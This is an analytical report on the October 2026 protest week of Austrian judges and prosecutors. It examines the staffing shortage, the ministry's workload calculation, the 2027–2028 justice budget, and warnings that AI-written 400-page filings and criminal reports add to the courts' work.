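# The October 2026 protest of Austrian judges and prosecutors and their warning about 400-page AI-written filings

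## The protest week and how Austrian courts are staffed

The *Aktionswoche für den Rechtsstaat* ("week of action for the rule of law") was a protest by Austria's judges and prosecutors that ran from Monday 12 to Friday 16 October 2026. They held almost no hearings, sent out no decisions that could wait and gave the public no new appointments. They wanted more colleagues. News.at's *Justiz protestiert die ganze Woche* (2026) reports their estimate, based on Justice Ministry figures, that Austria lacks about 250 judges and 60 to 70 prosecutors, and that the federal budget for 2027 and 2028 pays for none of these posts.

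Some of the attention from abroad was about AI. Gernot Kanduth, the president of the judges' association, warned that AI can very quickly write 400-page filings (written submissions to a court) that take a person many times as long to read. Colliander (2026), in *Österrikes domare lägger ner arbetet*, reported the remark on the Swedish business site Realtid under a headline about the judges "drowning in AI", though most of the article is about posts and money.

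### Courts, prosecutors and posts

Austria has 113 district courts (*Bezirksgerichte*), 20 regional courts (*Landesgerichte*, including the specialised ones in Vienna), four higher regional courts and, at the top, the Supreme Court. Every ordinary case begins at a district or regional court, depending on its subject and how much is at stake. District courts take smaller civil claims, family and tenancy matters and minor offences. Regional courts take larger and more serious cases and also hear appeals from the district courts. About 1,478 judges work at these two levels, according to Colliander, and the dispute over judges' jobs is mostly about them.

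Prosecutors have their own offices. Anyone may send in a criminal report (*Anzeige*) about a suspected offence. Prosecutors examine every report, direct the investigation and decide whether to bring a charge.

Austrian judges and prosecutors work for the federal state, so a complaint about crowded courtrooms became an argument about the federal budget. A post (*Planstelle*) is a job for a judge or prosecutor authorised by the federal staffing plan. Parliament passes that plan together with the budget. The Justice Minister can negotiate for posts when the government draws up its budget, but cannot create one alone. A court president cannot hire a judge either, however heavy the court's caseload is.

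Future judges first go through a preparatory service, which can also run short of money. A member of the Austrian Parliament asked why only four of 17 planned candidates had taken the oath. The Justice Minister replied that nobody has a right to appointment, even though for a long time everyone proposed by the selection panel at Vienna's higher regional court had been admitted.

The Justice Ministry estimates how many judges the courts need using a staffing calculation abbreviated as PAR. It compares the caseload with the number of judges available and expresses the result as a workload percentage, where 100% means there are just enough judges for the work. Vorarlberg, the westernmost province, has 64 posts but needs 78, a workload of about 122%.

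The judges like to cite the estimate because the ministry made it. VOL.AT's *Justice Budget Causes Concern Among Judges* describes a demand for 200 more posts, based on the estimate and on the extra work from recent laws.

### Who called the protest

Three bodies organised the week together: two professional associations, one for judges (*Vereinigung der österreichischen Richterinnen und Richter*) and one for prosecutors, and the section for judges and prosecutors within the GÖD, the public service union. Kanduth heads the judges' association. Elena Haslinger heads the prosecutors' association, but her deputy, Anna-Maria Wukovits, spoke for the prosecutors during the protest. Martin Ulrich chairs the union section, whose members re-elected him in March (GÖD, 2026).

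In April 2025, before resorting to protest, Kanduth and Ulrich presented signatures collected from colleagues, many with personal notes about overload and the fear of no longer giving people a fair and speedy trial. GÖD (2025) published the accompanying demand to fill the vacant jobs and add the missing posts as soon as possible.

### From June to October

Kanduth, Ulrich and Wukovits announced the protest week in a joint statement on 22 June 2026. The government had just put forward a two-year budget with no new posts for judges or prosecutors, and Kurier's *Justiz kündigt Protestwoche gegen fehlende Personalaufstockung an* (2026) names their disappointment over it as the trigger. The three said that from 12 to 16 October there would be no hearings, no decisions issued and no new appointments, except in urgent matters, and that courts around the country would hold information events. In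 June the associations also doubted that digitalisation or AI could solve the staffing problem in the short run.

The organisers chose October deliberately. If the average workload is 120%, as Kanduth says, judges do twelve months' work in ten (12 divided by 1.2), so by the end of October they have done all the work that the existing posts are supposed to cover in a year. The motto of the week was therefore "100 % erreicht. Was jetzt?" ("100% reached. What now?"). Kanduth also described the workload as a six-day week. The end-of-October date is only as accurate as the staffing calculation behind the 120% figure.

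Parliament passed the budget in July anyway. On 8 July Justice Minister Anna Sporrer, a Social Democrat, told the National Council, the chamber that votes on the budget, that courts and prosecutors were working at their limit. She said that there were no additional posts and that the associations were right to demand them. Selma Yildirim, from the same party, thanked the representatives of the judges, the prosecutors and the union, according to the parliamentary record.

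Dominik Oberhofer, a member of parliament, then complained in the newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung about investigations that take too long. The Tyrolean branches of the judges' association and the union section replied on 17 July with an open letter, *Offener Brief an Herrn Nationalratsabgeordneten Dominik Oberhofer* (Außerlechner and Renzler, 2026). They wrote that they were surprised to hear this from someone who had voted for the budget days earlier yet seemed unaware of the shortage. They quoted the minister's speech in response and invited him to join the protest.

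The presidents of all four higher regional courts and all 20 regional courts, and the heads of all 113 district courts, signed a declaration of support for the judges. Kanduth (2026) made it public on 3 August in *Bundesweit geschlossen für den Rechtsstaat*. The signatories wrote that only additional posts would permanently lower the workload. They also asked for compensation for judicial officers and part-time judges who faced a loss of real income, a request that later got much less notice. With these court leaders supporting the protest week, a judge who scheduled no hearings during it had little reason to expect trouble from superiors.

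The other staff of the justice system joined on 14 September. They have a separate union within the GÖD, the *Justizgewerkschaft*, and its chair, Werner Gschwandtner, warned that the whole system would collapse without more people. Besides judges and prosecutors, Gschwandtner said, the country lacks around 200 *Diplomrechtspfleger*, trained court officers who decide routine matters in a judge's place. The statement from GÖD (2026) turned the protest into practical advice for each office:

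- keep hearings and interviews to a minimum, or postpone them, as far as the law allows;
- suspend counter hours and give out no new appointments;
- issue only those documents that cannot wait.

Gschwandtner also put the symbolic date earlier. He said the justice system had done its year's work by the middle of October, and that every hour from the 12th onward lacked proper staff cover. That does not quite fit the associations' figure of 120%, which gives a date at the end of October, a fortnight after the protest. To finish a year's work by 11 October, the system would have to run at roughly 128%, and Gschwandtner gave no workload figure to support that.

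On Monday 12 October the organisers opened the week with a press conference in the Palace of Justice in Vienna. Ulrich acknowledged that Sporrer had shown understanding but said nothing had come of it in the budget talks, where the posts had melted "like snow in the sun". Wukovits said, "Stop, we simply can't go on." Kanduth asked for 100 additional posts within a year as a first step and said the associations would otherwise discuss further measures. At the end of November they called for a justice summit and a binding plan by the end of January 2027 (Kanduth, 2026, *Fast 400 Planstellen fehlen. Die Bundesregierung muss rasch handeln*).

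The first political reactions came the same day. trend's *Justiz protestiert gegen "eklatante Unterbesetzung"* (2026) reports that Sporrer thanked the staff but replied that the state's finances must come first. According to Colliander, she also said she supported the protest week, although the judges were protesting against her budget. Alma Zadić of the Greens, Sporrer's predecessor as minister and now in opposition, fully backed the protest.

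Courts in many parts of the country then held their information events, where judges and prosecutors described their working day and their demands. The largest gathering on record was in Vienna, where 485 judges and prosecutors came to a protest meeting at the regional criminal court on Wednesday 14 October, according to *Nach der Aktionswoche*, an editorial for the judges' association (Summer, 2026).

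### What stopped and what went on

The suspension covered three kinds of work, of which hearings were the most visible. Judges set their own hearing dates and had sixteen weeks' notice from the organisers, so many could keep the week free without cancelling anything.

The protest also affected the issuing of decisions. Parties cannot act on a court's written decision until it reaches them, and in civil cases the time for an appeal runs from its delivery. A judge who finishes a judgment but does not send it out therefore delays the outcome without having done any less work. In June the associations had spoken of issuing no decisions apart from urgent ones, but the practice was milder. Summer mentions only final decisions that could be deferred.

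The last was the *Amtstag*, or office day, when people can go to a district court without a lawyer, ask for guidance and have court staff take down a claim or an application. Judges skipped these appointments unless they were urgent. This mainly affected people without a lawyer, since those who have one seldom need an office day.

Urgent cases went ahead. The *Justizgewerkschaft* exempted detention cases, since a court cannot keep someone in a cell for an extra week because of a budget protest. It also exempted matters with a legal deadline and interim injunctions, which are quick provisional orders that can, for instance, keep a violent partner out of a home. Outside the courtroom, judges continued to prepare cases for later hearings and work through those they had already heard.

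Summer puts the number of hearings held across Austria that week at about 300, against some 7,000 in a usual week. Most accounts of the protest repeat this drop of around 96%, but the figure of 300 began as a forecast. Schilly (2026), in *Richterin über Gründe des Justizstreiks*, reported it on the afternoon of the first day, with four days of the week still to come, and an hour earlier Heute's *Unbezahlte Mehrarbeit* (2026) had given a range of 300 to 400. Summer gave it as the outcome three weeks after the protest, but did so on behalf of one of the organisers and without explaining how the hearings were counted. Because the comparison is with an ordinary week, it also doesn't show how many people lost a hearing that had already been scheduled. None of this makes it likely that the true number was very different, and even 400 hearings would be a drop of more than 90%.

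### A strike or a cry for help

Austrian newspapers mostly called the protest a strike. Heute wrote that the judges were on strike, and did so again in *Rechtsstaat in Gefahr* (2026). The regional daily Vorarlberger Nachrichten reported that the justice system was striking nationwide for a week, directly above an interview with a judge who said there was no strike.

Martina Krismer-Palm, a judge at the district court in Bludenz who chairs the Vorarlberg branch of the judges' association, told Schilly, "It is not a stoppage but a cry for help." The reasoning was that the work continued, since a judge who did not hold a hearing in October would have to fit it in later, on top of the others. Judges' hours depend on their caseload, and when files pile up they work evenings and weekends without overtime pay or time off in return.

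That is a fair account of a judge's week, and "strike" is misleading if it suggests empty offices. But the newspapers also had reason to use the word. A union and two professional associations had agreed to withhold a service on fixed days to press the state for something, and most people would call that a strike whatever the staff were doing at their desks. The organisers said from the start that they were not acting against the people who rely on the courts, but someone whose hearing moved to a later month probably found it hard to tell a stoppage from a cry for help. Krismer-Palm, whose field is family law, knows better than most that slow courts keep people waiting for rulings on maintenance, care allowance or contact with their children.

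## The judges' and prosecutors' case: more work than posts

The associations have made roughly the same argument since 2024. The courts get more cases, and parliament keeps passing laws that give judges and prosecutors new tasks, but the number of posts has barely changed. Staff make up the difference by working evenings and weekends. That works for a while, but eventually cases take longer and people lose trust in the courts. The associations later added AI to the argument as another source of work.

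Official figures exist for much of the judges' and prosecutors' case. In June 2026, four months before the protest, the Justice Minister answered 37 questions from members of parliament about posts, workload and resignations (Sporrer, 2026, *Auslastung der Gerichte und Staatsanwaltschaften österreichweit*). Her figures match those of the associations on the main point but differ on a few others.

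### The demand and its price

According to trend, Kanduth said at the press conference on 12 October that the district and regional courts were more than 250 judges' posts short, up from about 225 at the start of the year. The 100 posts Kanduth wanted as a first step would cover a little under a third of the total shortage, which includes about 70 missing prosecutors.

Two weeks earlier, Kanduth had told the Austrian news agency APA that a post costs about €140,000 a year and that full staffing would cost about €45 million, according to the interview as carried in News.at's *Justiz protestiert* (2026). At that price, 320 posts come to €44.8 million and the first 100 to €14 million. Court fees had recently gone up by 6%, which brings in €10 million to €11 million, and Kanduth estimated at the press conference that this would pay for 70 posts. Those posts would cost €9.8 million, so the money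 would cover them but not the full 100.

A shortage of trained people also limits hiring. Kanduth told APA that nobody could fill 300 posts overnight because the courts need trained people, and Colliander reports that the judges want to reach full staffing over two to three years. In *Wo wollen wir hin?*, an editorial in the Austrian judges' journal, Pfarrhofer (2025) cites a federal report's projection that 47.2% of judges and prosecutors will retire between 2024 and 2036. With about 2,640 posts, that is roughly 100 people a year. Sporrer's figures show that 136 new candidates entered the preparatory service in 2024 and only 77 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the state is training too few people to replace those who retire, let alone fill 100 extra posts.

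### More cases and more laws

GÖD's *Forderungen der Richter:innen an die künftige Bundesregierung*, a list of demands that Kanduth and Ulrich signed in 2024, reports that the district courts received 7% more civil disputes in the first nine months of that year than in the same months of 2023. It also reports increases of 12% in general civil disputes at the regional courts, 15% in employment disputes and 5% in criminal trials.

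The effect of new laws is harder to quantify. Austrian government bills come with an impact assessment that estimates, among other things, how many extra staff the change will need. Ulrich (2025), in *Weniger ist mehr!*, complained that the same sentence keeps appearing in these assessments, to the effect that the new law causes no significant extra work. Ulrich allowed that this may be true of a single amendment. But the courts get a long series of amendments, including an occasional very large one, such as the new rules on seizing phones and other data carriers in criminal cases. Ulrich could not recall parliament ever taking back a rule in a way that noticeably saved staff.

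The most recent example is a draft law against SLAPPs, lawsuits brought to intimidate critics. Judges would have to decide whether a claim is a SLAPP, deal with it quickly and sometimes impose a fine. Summer welcomes the aim and objects only to the finding in the impact assessment that, once again, no extra staff are needed. She estimates that recent laws would have required 30 to 40 additional posts, none of which the government created. In September, Kanduth gave a similar figure for the civil and criminal courts (more than 30) and put the need at the Federal Administrative Court, which reviews decisions by federal authorities, at a further 40 or more. Those 40 may partly explain why the associations were speaking of almost 400 missing posts by the end of November.

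Sporrer gives a different account of the laws. She wrote that the ministry quantifies every extra staffing need in the impact assessments, and that partly for this reason the staffing plans for 2020 to 2024 gave the justice system 645 posts, including 70 for judges and 88 for prosecutors. Summer's "none" can therefore only be true of the time since then. The Bundesministerium für Justiz (the Justice Ministry) had the same total of 12,516 posts in late 2025 as on 1 January 2024, and the government allowed no additional posts anywhere in the federal service for 2026. Checking whether the assessments are too low would require comparing the forecast hours with the actual hours for a few of these laws, which neither Ulrich nor Sporrer does.

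### Full courts that are short of judges

Hardly any posts for judges and prosecutors in Austria are vacant, although the word "shortage" suggests otherwise. According to Sporrer, all 2,065 judges' posts and all 578 prosecutors' posts were filled on 1 April 2026. She also checked 1 December of each year back to 2020. The judges' posts were all filled on those dates except in 2023, when 0.15% were vacant. The lowest rate for prosecutors was 96.8%, also in 2023.

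Sporrer can therefore report full staffing while Kanduth reports more than 250 missing judges, and both can be right, because she is referring to the posts in the staffing plan and he to the posts the plan ought to contain. Full staffing would also leave little basis for the associations' April 2025 demand to fill vacant jobs. The one real grievance of this kind was at the Federal Finance Court, where GÖD complained that more than 20 open posts had not been advertised. That court belongs to the Finance Ministry, so Sporrer's figures don't include it.

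To show how little the number of posts has grown, Kanduth said that the number of judges has risen by 3% since 2016, while the number of police has risen by 16%, lawyers by 17%, and ministers' personal staff by 123%, from 163 to 364 people. The size of ministers' staffs has little to do with how many judges Austria needs. The growth in police and lawyers is more relevant because it probably produces more cases, though the number of judges doesn't necessarily have to grow at the same rate.

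The 3% figure is plausible. If judges gained 70 posts between 2020 and 2024 and now have 2,065, that is growth of 3.5%. Prosecutors, however, gained 88 posts on top of about 490, an increase of 18%. Posts have lagged for judges, but prosecutors have had about as much growth as the police or the lawyers, in a shorter time, so their case has to depend on how much their work has grown.

### How the ministry works out the need

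The case then depends on how many judges the courts need, and the ministry's staffing calculation is the only official answer. Claudia Bandion-Ortner, then justice minister, explained to parliament in the Bundesministerium für Justiz's *Ergebnisse der Personalanforderungsrechnung II* (2010) how her officials and the consultancy Deloitte had built the current version.

The officials asked judges and prosecutors to record their working time. The sample covered about 835 people at 30 of the 141 district courts that existed at the time, 11 of the 20 regional courts and five prosecutors' offices, and nearly all of them took part. Each case had a card on which whoever worked on it noted the time. Other cards were for work on closed cases and work that belonged to no particular case. The officials left out two workplaces whose results were far from the average for no reason that anyone could find.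 They then divided the total hours for each type of case by the number of cases.

The resulting list of average times gives 280 for a general civil dispute at a district court, 94 for an uncontested divorce and 833 for dividing a divorcing couple's property. At the regional courts, a damages claim is listed at 1,403 and a jury trial at 3,311. Bandion-Ortner named no unit, but minutes would make sense, which would put the ordinary dispute at a bit under five hours and the jury trial at about 55 hours.

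With these averages the workload is a matter of multiplication and division:

- need = (number of cases × average time, added up over all types of case) ÷ one judge's working time in a year
- workload = need ÷ number of posts

The average times stay the same until someone measures them again. The calculated need therefore rises when the courts get more cases, but not when each case takes longer because the filings are longer or a new law adds a step. A dispute with a 400-page claim counts the same as one with a four-page claim. So the 225 and the workload percentages don't include any effect AI has on the length of filings.

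Kanduth told APA that the calculation is "very sparing", which is a good reason to accept it. A reason to doubt it is that it ignores time judges have saved since 2009, for instance through electronic files. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Sporrer mentions no newer survey and wants to delay a revision until the courts have worked with digital files and AI applications long enough to yield reliable data.

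She also warned against applying the calculation to single courts. The averages work for the whole country or a representative part of it, but become less accurate the smaller the unit. The 122% for Vorarlberg, which has 64 posts, is therefore probably less accurate than a figure for a larger area. Across the district of the higher regional court in Innsbruck, which covers Vorarlberg and Tyrol, the workload in 2025 was about 114% at both levels.

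The ministry has no such percentage for prosecutors. Officials measured prosecutors' working times while a large reform of criminal procedure was still changing their role in investigations. The averages soon no longer matched the job, so the ministry suspended this part of the calculation in close consultation with the prosecutors' representatives. It now makes internal estimates from the number of incoming cases. Ulrich put the shortage at about 45 prosecutors in mid-2025, and by October 2026 the figure was about 70. Neither Ulrich nor Wukovits showed how the shortage was calculated, so the figure for prosecutors is the weaker of the two numbers.

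### 120% or 115%?

Kanduth told APA that the district and regional courts have 1,478 judges, need over 1,700, and have an average workload of around 120%. These figures don't quite match, because 1,700 is only 115% of 1,478. At a workload of 120%, the courts would need about 1,774 judges, almost 300 more than they have.

Sporrer's figures for the last six years help to explain the mismatch:

| Workload | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
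|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional courts | 96.32% | 97.61% | 101.59% | 106.74% | 108.65% | 110.57% |
| District courts | 101.06% | 102.09% | 105.33% | 112.25% | 115.55% | 120.15% |

The 120% workload figure is for the district courts alone. The regional courts were at just under 111%, so the average across both levels is below 120%. If each level has about half the posts, the average is close to 115%, which matches a shortage of 225 on 1,478 posts. Even a shortage of 250 would give only 117%.

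Kanduth's figure of 1,478 is most likely the number of posts used in the calculation, not a head count. GÖD's list of demands quotes the calculation for 2023, with 1,451 posts, a need of 1,587 and therefore 136 missing, and adds that the courts got 27 more posts in 2024, which brings the total to 1,478. Sporrer lists 1,547 judges' posts for the same courts. If the ministry had divided a need of 1,703 by that number, the workload would be 110%, which is lower than either of its own two percentages for 2025. It must be using the smaller number, perhaps because some judges spend part of their time running the courts.

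So the slogan that a year's work is done by the end of October is true for the district courts. The regional courts reach that point in the last week of November. The two levels together reach it around 13 November, so "100% reached" was not yet true for the average judge in the protest week, or even at the end of October. The working week also comes to five and three-quarter days, slightly less than the six claimed.

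These corrections are small compared with the trend. The workload has risen every year at both levels, by 14 percentage points at the regional courts and 19 at the district courts. These figures are the strongest evidence for the judges' case because they come from the ministry itself. The presidents of the four higher regional courts, who have to distribute the posts, reached a similar conclusion in November 2024, when they warned that almost 200 judges' posts were missing, as Ulrich recounts.

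The official figures in the same table show a real shortage of judges only from 2022, later than Kanduth's account suggests. He told APA that judges had felt an enormous extra burden for six or seven years, but in 2020 and 2021 the regional courts had slightly more judges than they needed and the district courts had almost exactly enough. The pandemic may have reduced the number of cases in those two years.

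Between 2023 and 2024, the courts' workload rose by two to three percentage points even though they gained 27 posts, so the total need for posts grew by only about 4%. All four types of case in GÖD's list grew faster than that, so the list probably leaves out some that grew slowly or shrank.

### Overtime, delays and trust

Judges who have 15% too much work can work longer hours, spend less time on each case, or let files wait. The associations stress the longer hours. Kanduth told APA that Austrian courts are still among the fastest in Europe only because of this overtime, and that many colleagues work even on holiday or while ill. Außerlechner and Renzler wrote that unpaid extra work can prevent longer proceedings only for a limited time.

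The delays are mostly a prediction. That makes the argument hard to test, because as long as the courts stay fast, the associations can attribute this to overtime, which nobody records. It also helps explain why a finance minister can easily tolerate the problem. Sporrer pointed out that by law a judge's salary covers all extra work except on-call duties. If judges work off the entire surplus, the state receives unpaid work equal to 225 posts, worth about €31 million a year.

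Kanduth also said that more and more colleagues are leaving, including experienced people who can't take the pressure any longer, but official figures show resignations falling. Among more than 2,600 judges and prosecutors, 14 resigned in the peak year of 2022, followed by ten, nine and, in 2025, three. Sporrer is right that there is no upward trend. The count leaves out people who retire early or are off sick, so strain may show up there instead. Kanduth and Wukovits both spoke of illness too, but gave no figures.

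The speed of courts depends on more than the number of posts. For its 2015 report *Steuerung und Qualitätssicherung in gerichtlichen Strafverfahren am Beispiel ausgewählter Gerichte*, Austria's Court of Audit (Rechnungshof) examined about 800 criminal cases that five courts had finished in 2011 and 2012. Cases took an average of 2.2 months at the Graz-West district court and 17.3 months at the Döbling district court in Vienna. At the regional courts in Linz and Wiener Neustadt, they took 2.9 and 6.5 months. The auditors attributed the differences mainly to how efficiently individual judges worked, and found that the heads of the two faster courts supervised them properly.

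The audit is more than ten years old and covers only criminal cases, at courts deliberately chosen for their short or long proceedings, so it can't be used to work out how many judges Austria needs today. It does show that a slow court isn't proof of a staff shortage, because a 15% gap in staffing is not the main reason one court takes eight times as long as another.

Finally, Kanduth said that if the courts stop working, proceedings get longer, the economy suffers, and people eventually lose faith in the rule of law. Summer adds that a democracy index attributes its latest decline to the justice system's lack of resources. The worry that slow courts lose public trust is reasonable, but neither of them cites a measurement of trust in Austrian courts, and Summer's impression from the protest week was that people understood the judges very well.

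### The 400-page filings and the flood of criminal reports

The associations added AI to their case late. GÖD's 2024 demands list new laws and growing caseloads, but not AI. In October 2025 Pfarrhofer, a judge at the regional court in Linz and deputy chair of the union section, devoted part of his editorial to it. He wrote that people without any legal knowledge can now produce filings that sound plausible but are often grossly wrong, and that judges will have to deal with them. He already suspected that some of the filings he received were written with AI. He also saw easier access to the law as a benefit of AI.

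Kanduth's much-quoted warning comes from the APA interview of 26 September 2026. Colliander credits it to the public broadcaster ORF, but APA published the same wording more than two weeks before the Swedish article. Kanduth said that AI was already causing considerably more work. According to APA's summary, filings are getting longer and longer, and they come from lawyers but above all from people without a lawyer. The remark about the 400 pages comes next. The passage takes up a few sentences of a long interview about posts, laws and money.

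At the press conference on 12 October, Wukovits said that prosecutors' offices were suffering from a flood of criminal reports and that prosecutors had to work through submissions often written with AI. She said the new rules on seizing phones and on reimbursing defence costs were also creating work. In Vienna, where she works, each prosecutor has 40 to 60 open investigations on average. She gave no earlier figure, and the number of open investigations doesn't show how many began with an AI-written report.

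As reported, Kanduth did not say how many 400-page filings there have been, at which courts or since when, and there may have been only a handful. Wukovits said only "often". Neither explained how judges and prosecutors recognise that AI wrote a text, which matters because a year earlier Pfarrhofer could only suspect it. Other evidence is needed to establish whether filings in general have become longer and more numerous.

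At two minutes a page, a judge needs more than 13 hours to read a 400-page filing. If the values from 2009 are in minutes, the ministry's calculation allows less than five hours for an entire civil dispute at a district court, including the hearing and the judgment. One such filing would therefore disrupt a judge's week. But a judge who works 1,700 hours a year could read about 127 of them, so it would take over 3,000 a year to occupy 25 judges full-time, a tenth of the shortage that Kanduth described.

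Length matters less for criminal reports, because even a short, baseless one takes up a prosecutor's time. A tool that makes reports easier to write can therefore add to the work. The ministry uses the number of incoming cases to estimate how many prosecutors are needed, so a large increase in reports ought to show up in its internal figures.

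## The government's case: no money for new posts

Sporrer does not dispute the shortage. In July she told parliament that a six-day week was not unusual in many courts and prosecutors' offices. She disagrees with the associations about when the state can pay. She argues that it has to repair its finances first, because otherwise debt and interest will use up the money for everything the government wants to do later. Until then, in her view, relief has to come from fewer tasks, simpler procedures and better software.

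She made this case more fully and more strongly on 8 July, in the debate on the justice chapter of the budget, than in her short statement on the first day of the protest. According to the transcript, Nationalrat's *UG 13* (2026), she began with how well the courts still work. Austria has top scores in the EU Justice Scoreboard, the European Commission's yearly comparison of court systems, for the length of proceedings and for the trust of the public and of companies. Kanduth says the shortage will damage both speed and trust. The associations reply that only overtime keeps the courts fast. They may be right, but a finance minister who also has to pay for services that are already failing can reasonably give the courts lower priority.

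The Justice Ministry also runs one of those services, the prisons, from the same budget. They held 9,105 people in 8,298 places on 1 October 2025, according to Nicole Sunitsch of the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ). Judges can get through more files by working at the weekend, but longer hours don't relieve overcrowding. Sporrer called reducing the number of prisoners her top priority.

Sporrer also did better than most of her colleagues in the budget talks. Johanna Jachs of the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) said that the government wants to cut up to 2,000 posts in the federal administration but has exempted the justice system. Sporrer may refill every post vacated through retirement. About 100 judges and prosecutors retire each year, so if only every second one were replaced, as governments often do to save money, the courts and prosecutors' offices would lose some 50 people a year.

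### The budget for 2027 and 2028

The justice budget is €2,464 million for 2027 and €2,469 million for 2028. Sporrer said these amounts are €16 million and €21 million higher than in 2026, which implies a 2026 budget of €2,448 million. The budget therefore grows by about 0.7% in 2027 and 0.2% in 2028.

That is less than inflation, and Sporrer acknowledged that costs would rise too. Zadić, now the Greens' justice spokesperson, said that by 2028 the ministry would be 4.5% short of what it needs to keep running as it does now. That shortfall of about €111 million implies that costs grow by around 2.7% a year, which is a moderate assumption. Speakers from the governing parties called the budget stable or slightly higher, which is true only before inflation.

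Kanduth's figure for full staffing, €45 million a year, would be only 1.8% of the justice budget, but the first 100 posts alone would use up nearly all of the extra money for 2027.

Sporrer asked for posts. On 3 June she wrote to parliament that the staffing plans for the next two years were still under negotiation. Three days later, Lindorfer reported in the daily Kurier that Sporrer had failed to get any posts (*Doppelbudget*, 2026). In a Kurier editorial the same day, Gebhart complained that politicians were fighting more about posts than about reforms (*Stillstand in der Justiz*, 2026).

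In the July debate, Sporrer and Zadić also disagreed about whether the justice system will lose staff. Sporrer said that no posts would be cut. Zadić cited a June cabinet paper, approved by Sporrer, under which the number of full-time staff falls from 12,200 to 12,001 by 2029. Both can be right, because a ministry can keep a post in the staffing plan but leave it empty or fill it with someone who works part-time. According to Zadić, Sporrer had told a committee that the paper did not bind her, but the budget law did not permit her to exceed the limit. If Zadić is right and the ministry refills every judge's and prosecutor's post, most of the 199 job cuts will have to be made among other staff.

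### Who is to blame, and for what

None of the speakers in the July debate said the courts had enough judges. They argued about who had caused the problem and where the money to solve it should come from.

The three governing parties, the ÖVP, Sporrer's Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the liberal NEOS, blamed earlier governments. Selma Yildirim of the SPÖ was angry about €14 billion that a state fund had paid out without parliamentary oversight, money that is now missing. Sophie Marie Wotschke of NEOS reminded Zadić that she had herself been minister for five years. Sporrer added that the financial plan from Zadić's time allowed only €2.3 billion for 2027, €164 million less than the ministry will now get.

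On the first day of the protest, Zadić defended her record by saying that in her time the justice budget had grown by 50% and the government had created more than 600 posts, according to *trend*. Sporrer (2026) lists 645 posts, which supports the second figure, but only 158 of them were for judges and prosecutors. Another 40 were for trainee judges, who increase the number of judges only if there are posts for them later. Together, these 198 posts make up less than a third of the total.

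Sporrer does not break down the other 447. The ministry employs many people who are neither judges nor prosecutors, from court clerks to prison officers. Two of the newer jobs are meant to reduce judges' workload. Legal assistants research difficult questions, prepare large files and help draft decisions. Case managers fix hearing dates, arrange interpreters and experts, and prepare simple orders. Sporrer says the experience with both has been very good.

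Zadić can fairly claim to have expanded the justice system, but the shortage of judges also grew during her term, according to the ministry's workload percentages. The editorials and open letters of 2026 are about Sporrer's budget, but most of the shortage they describe arose before she took office.

### Where the money could come from

Kanduth used the growth of ministers' private offices mainly to argue that not everyone was contributing equally to repairing the budget. He said Sporrer's office had grown from nine people to 16. If each of the 201 people added to these offices across the government cost as much as a judge, which is only a guess, together they would cost about €28 million a year, more than half the cost of full staffing. The seven added to Sporrer's office would cost about €1 million.

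Court fees are a larger source. Zadić spoke in July of €70 million in additional fees, which she wanted to go directly to the courts instead of to the finance minister. Harald Stefan of the FPÖ said the budget assumes 6.2% more from fees in 2027, which would be about €70 million if the fees now yield about €1.1 billion. That fits with Sunitsch's statement that the ministry's total income will reach about €1.5 billion in 2027, a large part of it from fees. Kanduth's figure of €10 million to €11 million is too far from €70 million to describe the same thing, so Kanduth may have meant only some of the fees.

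At €140,000 a post, €70 million would pay for 500 posts, more than the associations have ever asked for. But the government has already counted on this money. Spending it on judges would increase the deficit or force another ministry to save more, so Sporrer's argument about the public finances still applies. The fees also have opponents inside the coalition, including Jakob Grüner of the ÖVP, who said that higher fees made access to the law more expensive and went against the government's own programme.

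The third candidate is a new federal prosecutor's office, the *Bundesstaatsanwaltschaft*, which is supposed to make the prosecution service more independent of politics. According to Heute's *Rot-pinkes Prestigeprojekt kostet jährlich 9 Millionen* (2026), it will cost €9 million a year, as much as 64 posts would cost. Sporrer and NEOS are its main supporters. Stefan called it unnecessary and said it was the only thing the ministry had money for. Klaus Fürlinger, whose party is in the government, was nearly as critical. He said the justice system was fairly united in wanting a few more posts instead of special projects, and that he was no longer sure this view was wrong.

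The FPÖ, through Christian Lausch, also proposed sending 2,000 foreign inmates to their home countries and spending the money saved on judges, prosecutors and prison staff. At €150 a day for each prisoner, he calculated that this would save €110 million a year. The arithmetic is right, but the home countries would have to agree to take the inmates back, and Sporrer expects recent changes to the law to produce only about 300 more departures a year. The state would also save less than €150 a day for each inmate who leaves, because a prison with fewer inmates still needs most of its guards and the whole building.

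After the protest, Summer pointed out that the government had found around half a billion euros for environmentally friendly building renovation. She did not object to the spending and wrote that a government has the right to set priorities. That sum would pay for full staffing for eleven years. Zadić made the same point in parliament when she called the justice budget a political decision. This is the best reply to Sporrer, because the state as a whole can afford 320 posts and the government has decided that other things are more urgent. Sporrer seems to have argued privately against that decision, which she has to defend in public.

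### Cutting tasks instead of adding posts

Sporrer's alternative to new posts is the *Aufgabenkritik*, a review of which tasks the courts could drop or do more simply. The ministry began it in 2025 with about 200 proposals from the associations and the higher regional courts. Officials took about nine months to review them with everyone involved and presented a final report in April 2026.

Parliament passed the first measures in the summer together with the budget. Sporrer gave the example of a change to the *Schöffengericht*, a criminal court in which lay judges sit alongside professionals. The law now sets higher value limits for these courts, so a single judge can try more cases. The courts assemble fewer panels, but a judge still has to hear the witnesses and write the judgment.

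The next 17 measures are due to take effect on 1 April 2027. Sporrer has also announced plans to simplify criminal procedure and reform civil procedure. All courts and authorities should have electronic files by the end of 2026. The ministry is developing its own AI tools, partly to summarise long filings.

In June, Sporrer wrote to parliament that such projects would ensure the ministry could recognise bottlenecks "in individual areas" early and cushion them with the money it had. But her own figures already showed a workload above 100% at the district and regional courts in every part of the country.

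Summer reports that, by internal estimates, the roughly 210 proposals together would save the work of only 10 to 15 posts. She does not explain the estimate, and the associations have an interest in a low figure. But many of the proposals came from the associations, so they know what is in the package. Even if the true saving were three times as large, it would cover about a seventh of the shortage. Sporrer has not published her own figure in reply, though doing so would be the easiest way to show that the review can replace posts.

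A separate plan would merge 16 of the 113 district courts. A working group drew up the list in 2019, and Sporrer says she has to consider it. Some family and city courts have workloads of 130% or 140%, while some small courts have one or two judges and too little to do. She described a court with one and a half judges' posts where the full-time judge was on leave and the other drove 30 or 40 kilometres once or twice a week to keep it open. A judge in such a court handles everything from traffic accidents to inheritance and minor crimes, and cannot specialise.

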